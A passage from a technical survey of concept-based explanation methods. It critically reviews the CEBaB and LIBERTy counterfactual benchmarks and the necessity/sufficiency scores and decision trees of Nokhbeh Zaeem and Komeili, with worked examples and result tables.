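For a taxonomy, this means that a report of the effect of "animal" should state the mix of animals used. The mix could follow the frequencies in the training data, or it could weight every kind of animal equally, as the formula for colours weights every colour. With equal weights, a list of twelve dog breeds and one fish gives an effect for "animal" that is mostly the effect for dogs. The analyst also has to decide what "no animal" means, because an empty field and a field with a tractor can get different farm scores.

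The mix matters less when the subtypes have similar effects. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes a consistency condition from earlier work, which requires all the detailed changes that produce the same change in the general variable to have the same consequences. An analyst can check this by estimating the effect of each species separately. If cows, dogs and sharks all change the score by about +0.3, then "animal" has an effect of about +0.3 for any mix. "Dog" can be ambiguous in the same way if huskies and poodles affect the score differently, so choosing a more specific concept doesn't guarantee a clear answer.

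## CEBaB and LIBERTy: checking explanations against counterfactual texts

Researchers can also use causal effects to test other explanation methods. If two versions of a text differ in one concept, a good method should predict the difference in the model's output. Abraham and colleagues paid people to write the second version for CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the second version, following an explicit model of how the concepts affect one another.

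### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

CEBaB starts from 2,299 short reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. It covers four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each is positive, negative or, if the review does not say, unknown. Crowdworkers rewrote reviews to meet a goal, such as making the service positive, while keeping everything else the same. If a review praised the lobster but complained about a rude waiter, they might make the waiter friendly, or leave him out if the goal was "unknown". With the edits, the dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it an overall rating of one to five stars.

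The majority label matched the editor's goal for 99% of the edits. But two people can reach the same goal with different words. In 176 cases, two workers edited the same review towards the same goal, and the resulting star ratings mostly differed by no more than one star. Abraham and colleagues consider this variation a minor problem. It matters more for single reviews than for averages, because one star is more than the average effect of some concepts.

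The table shows the average effect, in stars, of changing a concept from negative to positive. One column gives the change in people's ratings, and the other the change in ratings predicted by BERT, a language model the researchers trained on the reviews.

| Concept | People's ratings | BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

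BERT seems to give too much weight to service. A faithful explanation of BERT should therefore report an effect of about 1.42 for service, even though 0.98 is closer to how diners judge restaurants.

### Measuring the error

To score a method, Abraham and colleagues compare its prediction with the actual change for each pair of texts. The model's output f(x) is a list of probabilities, one per star rating. If x′ is the edited version of x, and M(x, c′) is the change that the method predicts for the new concept value c′, then

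error = average of Dist(f(x′) − f(x), M(x, c′)) over all pairs.

They use three distances. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it depends only on the directions of the two changes. The norm difference compares only their sizes. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between them, which depends on both direction and size.

Take a model with three classes (negative, neutral and positive), and suppose that an edit changes their probabilities by −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Two wrong predictions would score as follows:

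| Predicted change | Cosine distance | Norm difference | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0, +0.2), too small | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| (+0.5, 0, −0.5), wrong direction | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |

A method can look perfect on one distance and bad on another, so the choice of distance affects the ranking.

### A simple baseline beats most methods

The baseline, Approx, requires no theory of how the model works. To estimate how the model's output would change if the service had been good, it searches for a real review by someone else in which the service is good and the other three concepts have the same values as in the original. The estimate is the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. This is a form of matching, the statistical method that Goyal and colleagues doubted would work for photographs.

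The other methods were:

- ConExp, the baseline from the CaCE experiments, which does not adjust for confounding.
- S-Learner, which fits a logistic regression to the model's outputs with the concept labels as inputs, then changes one label.
- TCAV, which here returns the sensitivity to a step along a concept's direction for each input, instead of counting positive signs.
- ConceptSHAP, which divides credit among the concepts.
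- INLP, which trains a linear classifier for a concept, removes the direction it uses from the activations, and repeats this until no linear classifier can find the concept.
- CausaLM, which retrains the language model to forget a concept while retaining a correlated one.

Like Shapley R², ConceptSHAP averages what a concept adds over all orders of entry. Let η(S) be the result that can be achieved using only the concepts in a set S. In the original method, this is the accuracy that remains when the activations have to be rebuilt from those concepts' directions alone. With m concepts, the share of concept C is

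Σ over sets S without C of [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S with C) − η(S)],

where |S| is the number of concepts in S. The second bracket is what C adds to the set. With four concepts, the weight is 1/4 when S is empty, 1/12 for each of the three sets of one and the three sets of two, and 1/4 for the set of three. Entering first, second, third or last therefore counts equally. For CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues replaced accuracy with the class probabilities for a single review.

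These were the errors for BERT with five star ratings:

| Method | Cosine distance | Norm difference | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ConExp | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

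Approx had the smallest norm difference and practically tied with INLP for cosine distance. S-Learner had the smallest L2 distance. TCAV did no better than a random guess on direction, and ConceptSHAP did worse. Missing concepts can't explain these two results, because the four concepts had a completeness above 0.9.

The comparison put TCAV at a disadvantage, though. Its concept direction separated reviews that mention the food, favorably or not, from reviews that don't. TCAV also wasn't given the concept's new value, so it predicted the same change for a review whether the edit made bad food good or removed any mention of it. The result shows that this version of TCAV cannot predict the effect of an edit, but Kim and colleagues didn't design the method to do that.

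These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because they concern small models such as BERT and GPT-2 and the ranking changed a year later. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rewrite each review with one concept changed and the confounding concepts held fixed, then ran the explained model on the rewritten reviews. Averaged over the three distances and five explained models, the error was 0.32, or 0.30 if the prompt included three worked examples. The error was 0.58 for Approx and 0.66 for picking a random review with the new concept value. A much smaller language model trained on CEBaB's human edits had the lowest error, 0.28.

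### Building a text from a causal model

CEBaB's reviews are short, and its four concepts are related in simple ways. Toker and colleagues also object that its human edits only approximate the true counterfactuals, which are unknown. They therefore built LIBERTy from structural causal models, which determine the true counterfactuals by construction.

A structural causal model has an equation for each endogenous variable, such as a job applicant's education, that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. The exogenous variables, which include the noise terms, are background factors whose values are set outside the model. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and must not contain loops.

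In LIBERTy, the text is also an endogenous variable. Its "equation" is the language model GPT-4o, which receives the concept values and writes, for example, a personal statement for a job application. GPT-4o also receives a persona, with details such as why the applicant chose the career, and a template, abstracted from real statements, that sets the structure. These two background texts keep the output from being repetitive. LIBERTy runs GPT-4o without random sampling, so that the same input gives the same output. Otherwise, two versions of a text could tell entirely different stories by chance.

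Producing a counterfactual then takes three steps, which follow a procedure by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Keep the background factors of the original text, meaning every noise value, the persona and the template.
2. Set one concept to a new value.
3. Recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again from the updated values.

The dataset of job applications makes the second and third steps concrete. Its concepts are gender, race, age group, education, socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering and certificates, and the outcome is the applicant's quality. Each value has a number. For instance, education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). The equation for education is

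E = 0.4 × (R + A + G) + noise,

rounded to a whole number between 0 and 3, where R, A and G stand for race, age group and gender. The other equations have the same form. Take a Hispanic woman in the middle age group, for whom R = 1, A = 1 and G = 0, and change her gender to male (G = 1). The equations below are LIBERTy's, with S, W, V and C for status, work experience, volunteering and certificates, but the noise values are invented:

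| Concept | Sum before rounding | Noise | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4(R + A + G) + noise | 0.5 | 1.3, bachelor's | 1.7, master's |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.45E + 0.25A + noise | 0.2 | 0.90, medium | 1.35, medium |
| Work experience | 0.5A + 0.3E + noise | 0.1 | 0.9, 6–10 years | 1.2, 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | 0.2E + 0.3S + noise | −0.35 | 0.15, no | 0.35, no |
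| Certificates | 0.15(E + W) + noise | 0.1 | 0.40, no | 0.55, yes |
| Quality | 0.3(E + V + C + W) + noise | 0.4 | 1.0, potential hire | 1.6, recommended |

Gender has no direct arrow to quality, but changing gender still affects quality through education and certificates. The new statement will therefore mention a master's degree and a certificate as well as a man. If a classifier's score rises, the increase is the total effect of changing gender, including the effects of the degree and certificate.

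### Three datasets and two scores

Besides the job applications, LIBERTy contains interviews with nurses and posts to a medical forum. A model predicts whether the nurse experiences violence at work from the interviews, and whether the disease is migraine, sinusitis or influenza from the posts. The texts average 310 to 350 words. In the medical posts, the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom does not change the disease.

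Toker and colleagues applied eight explanation methods to five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on about 1,500 texts from each dataset, and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without any training on the data. The explanation methods learned from a separate set of 500 texts without counterfactuals. The test sets contained between 932 and 1,317 pairs.

Error distance, the first score, is the mean of CEBaB's three distances. Zero is perfect.

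The second score, order-faithfulness, asks whether a method correctly says which of two changes has the larger effect. Gat and colleagues had proposed this as a minimum requirement for a faithful explanation. It suits methods whose scores have no natural scale. For one text and two concept changes, LIBERTy subtracts one effect from the other, for both the actual effects and the predicted ones. The score is the share of output classes for which the two differences have the same sign. Suppose the classes are weak, qualified and outstanding:

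| | Weak | Qualified | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect of education minus that of gender | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Predicted effect of education minus that of gender | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The signs agree for two of three classes, so the score is 0.67. A perfect method scores 1, and random signs would score about 0.5 on average.

### Results for single texts

The benchmark includes five kinds of matching. Each searches the 500 texts for those that have the new concept value and most resemble the original. It then averages over the best three. The table gives the average scores for single texts:

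| Method | How it works | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | Compares activations of a DeBERTa model trained to predict the outcome | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Compares predicted probabilities of all concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Requires the other predicted concepts to match | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Sentence matching | Compares activations of a general model of sentence meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
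| Pretrained matching | Compares activations of DeBERTa before training on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| LLM-written counterfactuals | Gemini-1.5-Pro, a large language model (LLM), rewrites the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linear erasure (LEACE) | Removes the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Fine-tuned matching clearly performed best, but part of its lead may come from the fact that the explainer and one of the explained models are both DeBERTa models trained to predict the same outcome. Fine-tuned matching scored 0.16 and 0.88 when explaining the DeBERTa model. For GPT-4o, it scored 0.48 and 0.70, barely better than sentence matching, which scored 0.53 and 0.67.

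The win is also surprising because a model trained to predict the outcome tends to place texts with the same outcome close together. Its best match for a text should therefore often get the same prediction as the original, which would make the estimated effect too small. On CEBaB, Gat and colleagues tested a similar method with a sentence model trained to predict star ratings. With a single match, its error was 0.66, the same as for random matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task produces more meaningful neighbours. They describe their matching results as in line with the earlier ones, but that is not true for this method. Until someone explains the difference, it is too early to recommend fine-tuned matching in general.

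LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations that stops any linear classifier from detecting the concept. As in amnesic probing, the resulting change in the model's output is the concept's estimated effect. This only makes sense where removing a concept amounts to setting it to "absent", which is true of a headache but not of gender, since erasing gender does not turn a woman into a man. Toker and colleagues therefore used LEACE only on the medical posts, with the three models they had trained. For these posts and models, fine-tuned matching averaged 0.29 and 0.79, and LLM-written counterfactuals averaged 0.59 and 0.47, so erasure and rewriting were about equally bad at ordering effects.

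LEACE's low score may have a technical cause. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers fitted the erasure to the final layer's activations but applied it at the embedding layer, the model's first, where the same concept can have a different direction. If this description is accurate, the experiment is weak evidence about erasure itself.

### Ranking concepts for a whole dataset

LIBERTy combines ConceptSHAP with TCAV by dividing the credit among concept activation vectors. This gives one importance score per concept for a whole dataset. The combined method does not predict how a particular applicant's score changes when a bachelor's degree becomes a master's, so Toker and colleagues tested it only as a global explanation. They could have adapted it to explain single inputs, as CEBaB did, but kept the methods in their usual form. The test also needs access to a model's activations,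 so they could run it only on the three trained models.

The correct ranking orders concepts by the sum of their absolute average effects on all output classes, averaged over all changes to each concept. Global order-faithfulness is the share of concept pairs that a method puts in the right order.

| Dataset | ConceptSHAP with TCAV | Fine-tuned matching, same three models |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse interviews | 0.44 | 0.92 |
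| Medical posts | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Job applications | 0.45 | 0.84 |

A random ranking would score about 0.5. For DeBERTa on the medical posts, the symptoms with the largest effects were light sensitivity, facial pain and dizziness. ConceptSHAP ranked dizziness first, but nasal congestion second and weakness third.

ConceptSHAP measures how much a direction contributes to accuracy, which need not match how much the model's output changes when the concept changes. This is a more likely reason for its poor rankings than the fact that it targets direct effects while LIBERTy measures total effects. That difference could matter a great deal for the job applications, where changing gender also changes education. But ConceptSHAP did worst on the medical posts, where total and direct effects are nearly the same because only light sensitivity and nasal congestion affect another symptom. A single ranking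 is a noisy measure, since seven or eight concepts per dataset give only 21 or 28 pairs to order, but the average over nine rankings was also below 0.5.

### Why the LLM's rewrites won one test and lost the other

Toker and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2023 paper, attribute the reversal to how the reference texts were made. In CEBaB, people wrote them by changing as little of the original text as possible. An LLM asked to change one concept does the same, so its rewrites resemble the references. In LIBERTy, GPT-4o writes the whole text again from the new concept values, so a minimal edit does not resemble the reference.

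The earlier results support the first half of this claim. The best method on CEBaB was the small model trained on human edits, as one would expect if imitating the editors raises a method's score.

LIBERTy's published examples support the second half. In one, an applicant's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium. The new statement loses a passage about succeeding despite a poor background, as it should, but also gains a claim about leading teams. A minimal edit would not add that claim, and the claim might well raise a classifier's score. Matching has an advantage because its candidate texts also come from GPT-4o and share its writing style, whereas Gemini wrote the edits.

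Toker and colleagues also say that the LLM relies on rules of thumb instead of the mechanism that produced the data, but this part of their explanation fits the results less well. If the LLM's errors came mainly from misrepresenting how concepts affect one another, it should do best on the medical posts, where few concepts affect one another. It did worst there, with an error distance of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. For Llama-3.1 on those posts, order-faithfulness was only 0.10. Guessing would score much higher, so many of the rewrites probably left the model's output unchanged, giving differences of zero, which match neither a positive nor a negative sign.

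The choice of prompt also hurt the LLM's results slightly. The main experiments used the prompt that the paper reports worked best, which named the concepts to hold fixed and those that might change as a result. But in the paper's comparison on job applications, a prompt that listed all the concepts did slightly better, with 0.54 and 0.58 against 0.57 and 0.54. Gemini-1.5-Pro is also old by now, and a current model might write better counterfactuals.

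The reversal also bears on a proof by Gat and colleagues that explanations from approximate counterfactuals always rank average effects correctly. The proof assumes that the approximate texts get the same prediction, on average, as the texts a real intervention would produce. The LLM's rewrites seem not to meet that condition on LIBERTy.

CEBaB compares explanations with the actual change in a model's output between two texts that differ in a known way. Toker and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that it measures how well a method imitates human editing, not causal effects. An auditor who wants to know whether replacing "he" with "she" lowers an applicant's score needs a minimal edit, as in CEBaB. But if the question is how the model would treat the same applicant had he lived as a woman, the test needs a full counterfactual, as in LIBERTy, which also changes whatever his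 gender would have affected, such as his degree.

### Synthetic texts and invented causes

One objection to LIBERTy is that its data are artificial, since GPT-4o wrote the texts and the researchers wrote the equations. Real applicants don't write like GPT-4o, and their education isn't 0.4 times the sum of three codes plus noise. Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation is faithful or unfaithful to a model, whatever the model has learned, so if a model reacts to an invented correlation, a good method should report it. They also based the graphs on earlier research where they could, such as a study of violence against nurses in Minnesota, and they expect more and more real inputs to come from LLMs anyway.

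The reply is convincing about the reference effects, because the change in a given model's output between two texts is a fact, however the texts were produced. It is less convincing about the ranking of methods, because the reversal between the two benchmarks shows how much the ranking can depend on where the reference texts come from. A hospital choosing a method for notes written by doctors can't assume that the method ranked first on LIBERTy will also rank first on those notes.

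Thirteen annotators rated samples of the texts to check their quality. They found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the job applications. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive details. The annotators rated the pairs' plausibility as an original and its counterfactual at 4.4 out of 5 on average.

The pairs can also be used to study the models themselves. When an applicant's gender changed, GPT-4o's probabilities shifted by a total of 0.21, compared with 0.43 for DeBERTa. Toker and colleagues believe developers trained the larger models to react less to demographic details. The full results are more mixed, since in the nurse interviews Llama-3.1 reacted weakly to every concept, demographic or not, while GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than any other model.

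### A graph of causes is not a taxonomy

Toker and colleagues list the lack of "hierarchical structure" among CEBaB's limitations. Their own graphs have levels, with gender above education and education above certificates, but the arrows mean that one concept affects another, not that one is a kind of the other, as in a taxonomy.

The two structures also behave differently under an intervention. Making an animal a husky makes it a dog by definition, but whether changing the applicant's gender changes the degree depends on the noise. If the noise for education had been 0.1 instead of 0.5, the sums would have been 0.9 and 1.3, and both the woman and the man would have had a bachelor's degree. An analyst can also set education directly without changing gender.

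A benchmark of this kind could include a taxonomy, such as one that places "nasal congestion" under "respiratory symptom", if its equations specified the mix of symptoms behind the general concept. Neither CEBaB nor LIBERTy has a level of general concepts like this, and none of the methods they test arranges concepts in a tree, so their results cannot show whether a taxonomy makes explanations more faithful.

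## Necessary and sufficient concepts arranged in a decision tree

An auditor cannot tell from a single importance score whether everyone the network labels a doctor wears a lab coat, or whether everyone in a lab coat is labeled a doctor. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili score these two relations, necessity and sufficiency, separately. They then fit a decision tree to show how several concepts together lead to a class, which none of the methods discussed so far does.

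### A classifier copied from the network

The method starts by splitting the network into two parts at one layer. The first part turns a photograph into activations, and the second turns the activations into job scores. To detect lab coats, the analyst copies the second part, including its trained weights, and gives the copy a yes-or-no output. The analyst then trains the copy on photographs with and without lab coats, leaving the first part unchanged.

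Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili prefer this copy to a linear probe because early layers often hold a concept in a form that no weighted sum can extract. The copy also needs fewer examples because it starts from trained weights. Their main argument is that if the network uses the coat, its second part must be able to extract the coat from the activations, so a classifier with the same structure should be able to do so too. If the copy can't learn to detect the coat, they conclude that the coat could not have influenced the output.

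That conclusion is too strong, because training can fail when there are too few examples, and a concept can affect the output without being easy to detect. If a network responds to coats only in the 2% of photographs where they fill the frame, a coat classifier might do hardly better than guessing, even though coats affect some predictions.

The copy can also succeed even when the network ignores the concept, because it may learn to combine activations in a way the original never does. As with linear probes, success shows only that the concept can be decoded from the activations.

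The researchers recommend starting at the last layer, where training takes the least compute, and moving to earlier layers until the copy detects the concept. For example, a stethoscope may no longer be detectable in the last layer, even if "medical instrument" still is.

### Four relations and their scores

The analyst next runs the network and the copy on a sample of unlabelled photographs, which should resemble the inputs that the network will meet in use. Each photograph gets a class probability T and a concept probability C. There are four possible relations between the class and the concept, and each rules out one kind of photograph:

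| Relation | Meaning for "doctor" and "lab coat" | Counter-example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Every doctor has a coat | A doctor without a coat |
| Sufficient | Everyone in a coat is a doctor | A coat on someone else |
| Negative necessary | No doctor has a coat | A doctor in a coat |
| Negative sufficient | Everyone without a coat is a doctor | Someone else without a coat |

"Doctor" here means that the network predicts "doctor", whatever the person's real job.

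Since T and C are probabilities, the method needs a threshold t to decide what counts as a counter-example. For necessity, a counter-example has T above t and C below 1 − t. If F is the number of counter-examples, TP the number of photographs with T above t and C above 1 − t, and TN the number with T below t and C below 1 − t, then

P = TP / (TP + F)

R = TN / (TN + F)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

These are modified versions of precision, recall and the F1 score, which are standard measures of a classifier's accuracy.

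Suppose that at t = 0.5 the network labels 40 of 200 people as doctors, and the copy detects coats on 38 of them and on 10 of the other 160. P is 38/40 and R is 150/152, so F1 is 0.97. To score sufficiency, the analyst swaps the roles of class and concept. The counter-examples are now the 10 people in coats whom the network does not label as doctors, so P is 38/48, R is 150/160 and F1 is 0.86. The coat is therefore closer to necessary than to sufficient. For the two negative relations, the analyst replaces C with 1 − C.

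The final score is the area under the curve of F1 as t runs from 0 to 1. Low thresholds are the strictest. At t = 0.1, any photograph with a doctor probability above 0.1 must have a coat probability above 0.9. A score near 1 therefore requires the relation to hold even for photographs to which the network assigns a low doctor probability.

### When 0.5 is not neutral

In an earlier conference paper, which had no tree, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili took an area of zero to mean that there was no basis for a relation. The extended paper moves the neutral value to 0.5 and treats anything lower as evidence against the relation. Its proof assumes that T and C are independent and that each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions,

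P = Pr(C > 1 − t | T > t) = Pr(C > 1 − t) = t

R = Pr(T < t | C < 1 − t) = Pr(T < t) = t.

F1 is then 2t²/2t = t, and the area under this line is 0.5.

The outputs of trained classifiers are rarely spread evenly. Most are close to 0 or 1, and if the class is rare, nearly all are close to 0. T is then below almost any threshold, so R is close to 1. For an unrelated concept whose outputs are still evenly spread, P remains equal to t, and

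F1 ≈ 2t / (1 + t) = 2 − 2 / (1 + t).

The area under this curve is 2(1 − ln 2), or about 0.61. On the paper's scale, that would be evidence that the concept is necessary, even though it is unrelated to the class.

The distortion can be much larger if the concept's outputs are also close to 0 or 1. If an unrelated concept is present in a share c of the photographs, P equals c at every threshold, so its necessity score for a rare class is about 2c/(1 + c):

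| Share of photographs with the concept | Necessary | Negative necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.18 |

Common concepts thus look necessary for a rare class, and rare concepts look incompatible with it, whatever the network does. An analyst could correct for this by pairing each photograph's class probability with the concept probability of another photograph chosen at random. The score for these shuffled pairs is the right neutral value for that class and concept.

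### Coloured digits and planted captions

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili tested the scores on networks trained with planted clues. In one dataset, each class of handwritten digits had its own pair of colours, chosen so that no straight boundary could separate one pair from another, which makes them hard for a linear probe. In the third layer of AlexNet, an older type of image network, the colours of the digit 1 scored 0.86 as a necessary concept for the class "1" and 0.93 as a negative necessary concept for the class "0".

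If the ten digits are equally common and the outputs are close to 0 or 1, an unrelated concept of the same frequency would score 0.18 and 0.90. The 0.86 is therefore clear evidence of an association, but the 0.93 is hardly above the 0.90 expected from an unrelated concept.

For the other dataset, the researchers added captions to photographs of dogs and cats. They trained one network on photographs whose captions always named the animal, and another on photographs captioned with random words. In a late layer of the first network, the caption "dog" had a necessity score of 0.98 for the class "dog". The second network showed no tangible relation between the caption and the class.

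The captions also show the benefit of a nonlinear concept classifier. In the third layer of the network with matching captions, the caption "cat" scored 0.78 as negative necessary and 0.89 as negative sufficient for the class "dog", in line with the design. With a linear classifier, all four scores were about the same.

### Do the scores measure causes?

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili calculate their scores only from which outputs occur together in a sample. They never change a concept to see what happens, although they describe the scores as measures of the causal relations that a network has learned.

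The earlier network outputs "doctor" exactly when it detects a stethoscope. Of 100 people with a stethoscope, 80 wear a lab coat, and of 100 without one, 20 do. The coat has no effect on the network, but the coat's necessity and sufficiency scores are both 0.80. If 98 of the people with a stethoscope and 2 of those without one wore a coat, both scores would be 0.98.

The caption result is ambiguous for the same reason. The paper does not specify which photographs produced the score of 0.98. If their captions also matched the animals, a network that used only the animals could get the same score, provided the caption was still detectable in that layer.

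The paper's notation adds to the confusion. It uses T ⇒ C for "the concept is necessary" but says that A ⇒ B means A is the reason for B, which would make the prediction "doctor" the reason for the coat.

Another caption experiment comes much closer to a causal test. The researchers took the network trained on matching captions and tested it on all four combinations of animal and caption, so half the captions were wrong. The caption "cat" scored 0.96 as negative necessary for the class "dog". If the combinations were equally common, a network that looked only at the animal would score about 0.5, because half the dogs had the caption "cat". The high score suggests that the network mostly followed the caption. This is good causal evidence because the researchers had broken the link between caption and animal, much as a randomised trial does. Applying the same formula to ordinary photographs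 would not provide good causal evidence.

The caption classifier might still respond partly to the animal, because it began as a copy of a network for telling dogs from cats and was then trained on captions over shuffled pixels. The main text gives no accuracy for it on the mixed photographs.

The researchers also calculated directional derivatives, whose signs TCAV counts. The derivative of the "dog" output in the direction of the "cat" caption was positive for every photograph in the sample, so TCAV would have given the caption the highest possible score. The results were similar when they used gradients of the nonlinear concept classifier instead of a linear direction.

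This is a serious failure of the derivative, but not quite a full test of TCAV, because the paper reports no comparison with random directions. It also does not specify the negative examples for the "cat" caption. If these had no caption, the direction could represent the presence of any writing, which might well raise the score for "dog" in a network that uses captions.

### Plausible concepts for photographs of places

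Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili also compared their method with Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), which explains a class by splitting its gradient into a weighted sum of concept directions, chosen one at a time. The network was a ResNet18 that recognises the 365 kinds of place in the Places365 photo collection. Both methods used the concept classifiers that came with IBD, so the experiment compares two ways of ranking concepts and does not test the copied classifier.

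The researchers calculated necessity scores on 10,000 photographs and took the seven highest-scoring concepts for each class. Three annotators then marked the concepts that they considered irrelevant to the class, with the majority deciding. These are two of the examples:

| Class | Highest necessity scores | IBD |
|---|---|---|
| Topiary garden | plant, hedge, tree, brush, flower, bush, sculpture | hedge, brush, tail, palm, flower, sheep, sculpture |
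| Soccer field | grass, pitch, grandstand, court, person, post, goal | pitch, field, cage, ice rink, tennis court, grass, telephone booth |

For the soccer field, the annotators found every concept in the necessity ranking relevant, but rejected cage, ice rink, tennis court and telephone booth, which IBD had listed. Overall, the necessity rankings contained fewer irrelevant concepts than IBD's.

The annotators were judging plausibility and could not know what the network used. A network might recognise both soccer fields and ice rinks by a large flat surface with painted lines, so an ice rink could belong in an explanation of a soccer field even though it seems out of place.

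The necessity score also has an advantage that has little to do with the network. With 365 classes, 10,000 photographs include only about 27 of each class, so R is close to 1 for most concepts. The ranking then depends mainly on P, which is roughly how often a concept appears in photographs of the class, and people will naturally find concepts that appear often relevant. "Person" is among the top seven concepts for soccer fields, art schools and dining halls, but it can hardly distinguish these places from one another.

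The check on the concept classifiers is a more convincing part of the comparison. The researchers looked at the photographs that scored highest for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" and found dirt fields, such as a horse-racing track. IBD had still used "elephant" as its fifth concept for rafts. Screening out such classifiers is sensible, and anyone using IBD could do the same.

The researchers think the layer merged the separate animals into a general concept of "animal". The photographs fit "bare ground" at least as well, so they are weak evidence that the network formed a more general concept.

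### What a tree adds for an either-or rule

To combine concepts, the analyst keeps those that the copies detect accurately and trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from them. The analyst can train one tree for the whole network or a smaller one for each class. In a simple demonstration with a class called "Red Zero", the tree checks for redness and the digit 0 and shows that the class requires both.

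Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili mention either-or rules as a case that linear methods cannot represent. The earlier network that responds when exactly one of A and B is present follows such a rule. As before, the two concepts are independent, and each is present half the time:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 |
| absent | present | 1 |
| present | absent | 1 |
| present | present | 0 |

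Setting either concept alone does not change the average output, so each concept has an average causal effect of zero. All four relation scores are 0.5 for both concepts because each kind of counter-example is equally common.

A two-level tree reproduces the rule exactly. It checks for A, then for B on both branches, and its four leaves correspond to the four rows of the table. Each leaf also defines a compound concept, which the analyst can score like any other. "A without B" has a sufficiency score of 1 and a necessity score of 0.57, since it always produces an output of 1 but accounts for only half of such outputs.

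The usual algorithms may fail to find this tree, however, because they are greedy. At each step, they choose the concept that best separates the outputs, without looking ahead. Half the outputs are 1 before the first split, and half are still 1 on each branch after a split on A, so the split brings no gain. A program that requires a minimum gain stops there and returns a single leaf.

Without that requirement, chance differences in the sample determine which concept the algorithm starts with. If the list contains A, B and 20 irrelevant concepts that are equally common, the algorithm has a 2 in 22 (9%) chance of starting with A or B. Any other start makes the tree larger and harder to read. A search of all two-level trees would find the rule, and with 22 concepts there are only 22 × 21 × 21 = 9,702 choices of concepts to check. The paper does not name its algorithm or test it on an either-or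 rule between concepts.

The two-level tree succeeds because it uses A and B together. A regression with an extra term for "both A and B" would also be exact, so the result doesn't require a hierarchy in any stronger sense. A tree that starts with B is just as good as one that starts with A, so the top position does not make a concept more important. Still, a small tree is probably easier for people to read than a formula with a product in it.

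### Trees for gardens and knees

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili fitted trees to two realistic networks. For the network that recognises places, the tree for "zen garden" shows which combinations of concepts lead to that class and which concepts rule it out. They also trained a single tree for all classes, but it was too long to print. A tree that can predict all 365 classes needs at least 365 leaves.

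The other network grades knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4. The researchers used 16,249 X-ray images with expert labels for the grade and the concepts, which are visible signs of the disease. In the decision tree, they turned each predicted concept into a yes or no, stopped splitting once a group had fewer than two images per class, and merged neighbouring leaves with the same grade. Branches where a sign is present usually lead to higher grades.

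This agrees with medical common sense but is a weak test of the explanation. Almost any tree that predicts the grades reasonably well would show the same pattern, because more signs generally mean a more severe case. A limit of two images per class also gives little protection against overfitting with so many images, so the lower branches may reflect chance patterns in the sample.

The obvious test is fidelity, the share of new images for which the tree and the network give the same answer. The researchers say that fidelity depends on how accurate the tree and the concept classifiers are, and that low fidelity would suggest missing concepts. But the main text gives no fidelity figure for any of the trees, so readers cannot tell whether the knee tree, for example, matches the network on 95% of images or on 60%.

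Errors in the concept classifiers can add up quickly. Suppose an analyst has the correct either-or tree, but the classifiers for A and B are each wrong 10% of the time, independently. The tree then gives the wrong answer whenever exactly one classifier is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, so fidelity would be 82% even though the rule is correct.

Even high agreement between the tree and the network would not show that the network uses the tree's concepts. For a class that makes up one in 365 photographs, a tree that always answers "no" agrees with the network 99.7% of the time. Confounding can also produce high agreement. Suppose lab coats and stethoscopes are both present or both absent in 98% of photographs, and "stethoscope" is not on the list of concepts. A tree that checks only for coats will then agree 98% of the time with a network that relies on stethoscopes. Editing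 the photographs to add coats to people without them would reveal the mistake.

### The probability of sufficiency

The scores of Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili ask whether a concept and a prediction occur together. Bjøru and colleagues use a counterfactual definition of sufficiency that asks what would happen if the concept changed. For a concept z and a prediction ŷ that can each be 0 or 1, the probability of sufficiency is

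PS = P(ŷ = 1 after do(z = 1) | z = 0, ŷ = 0).

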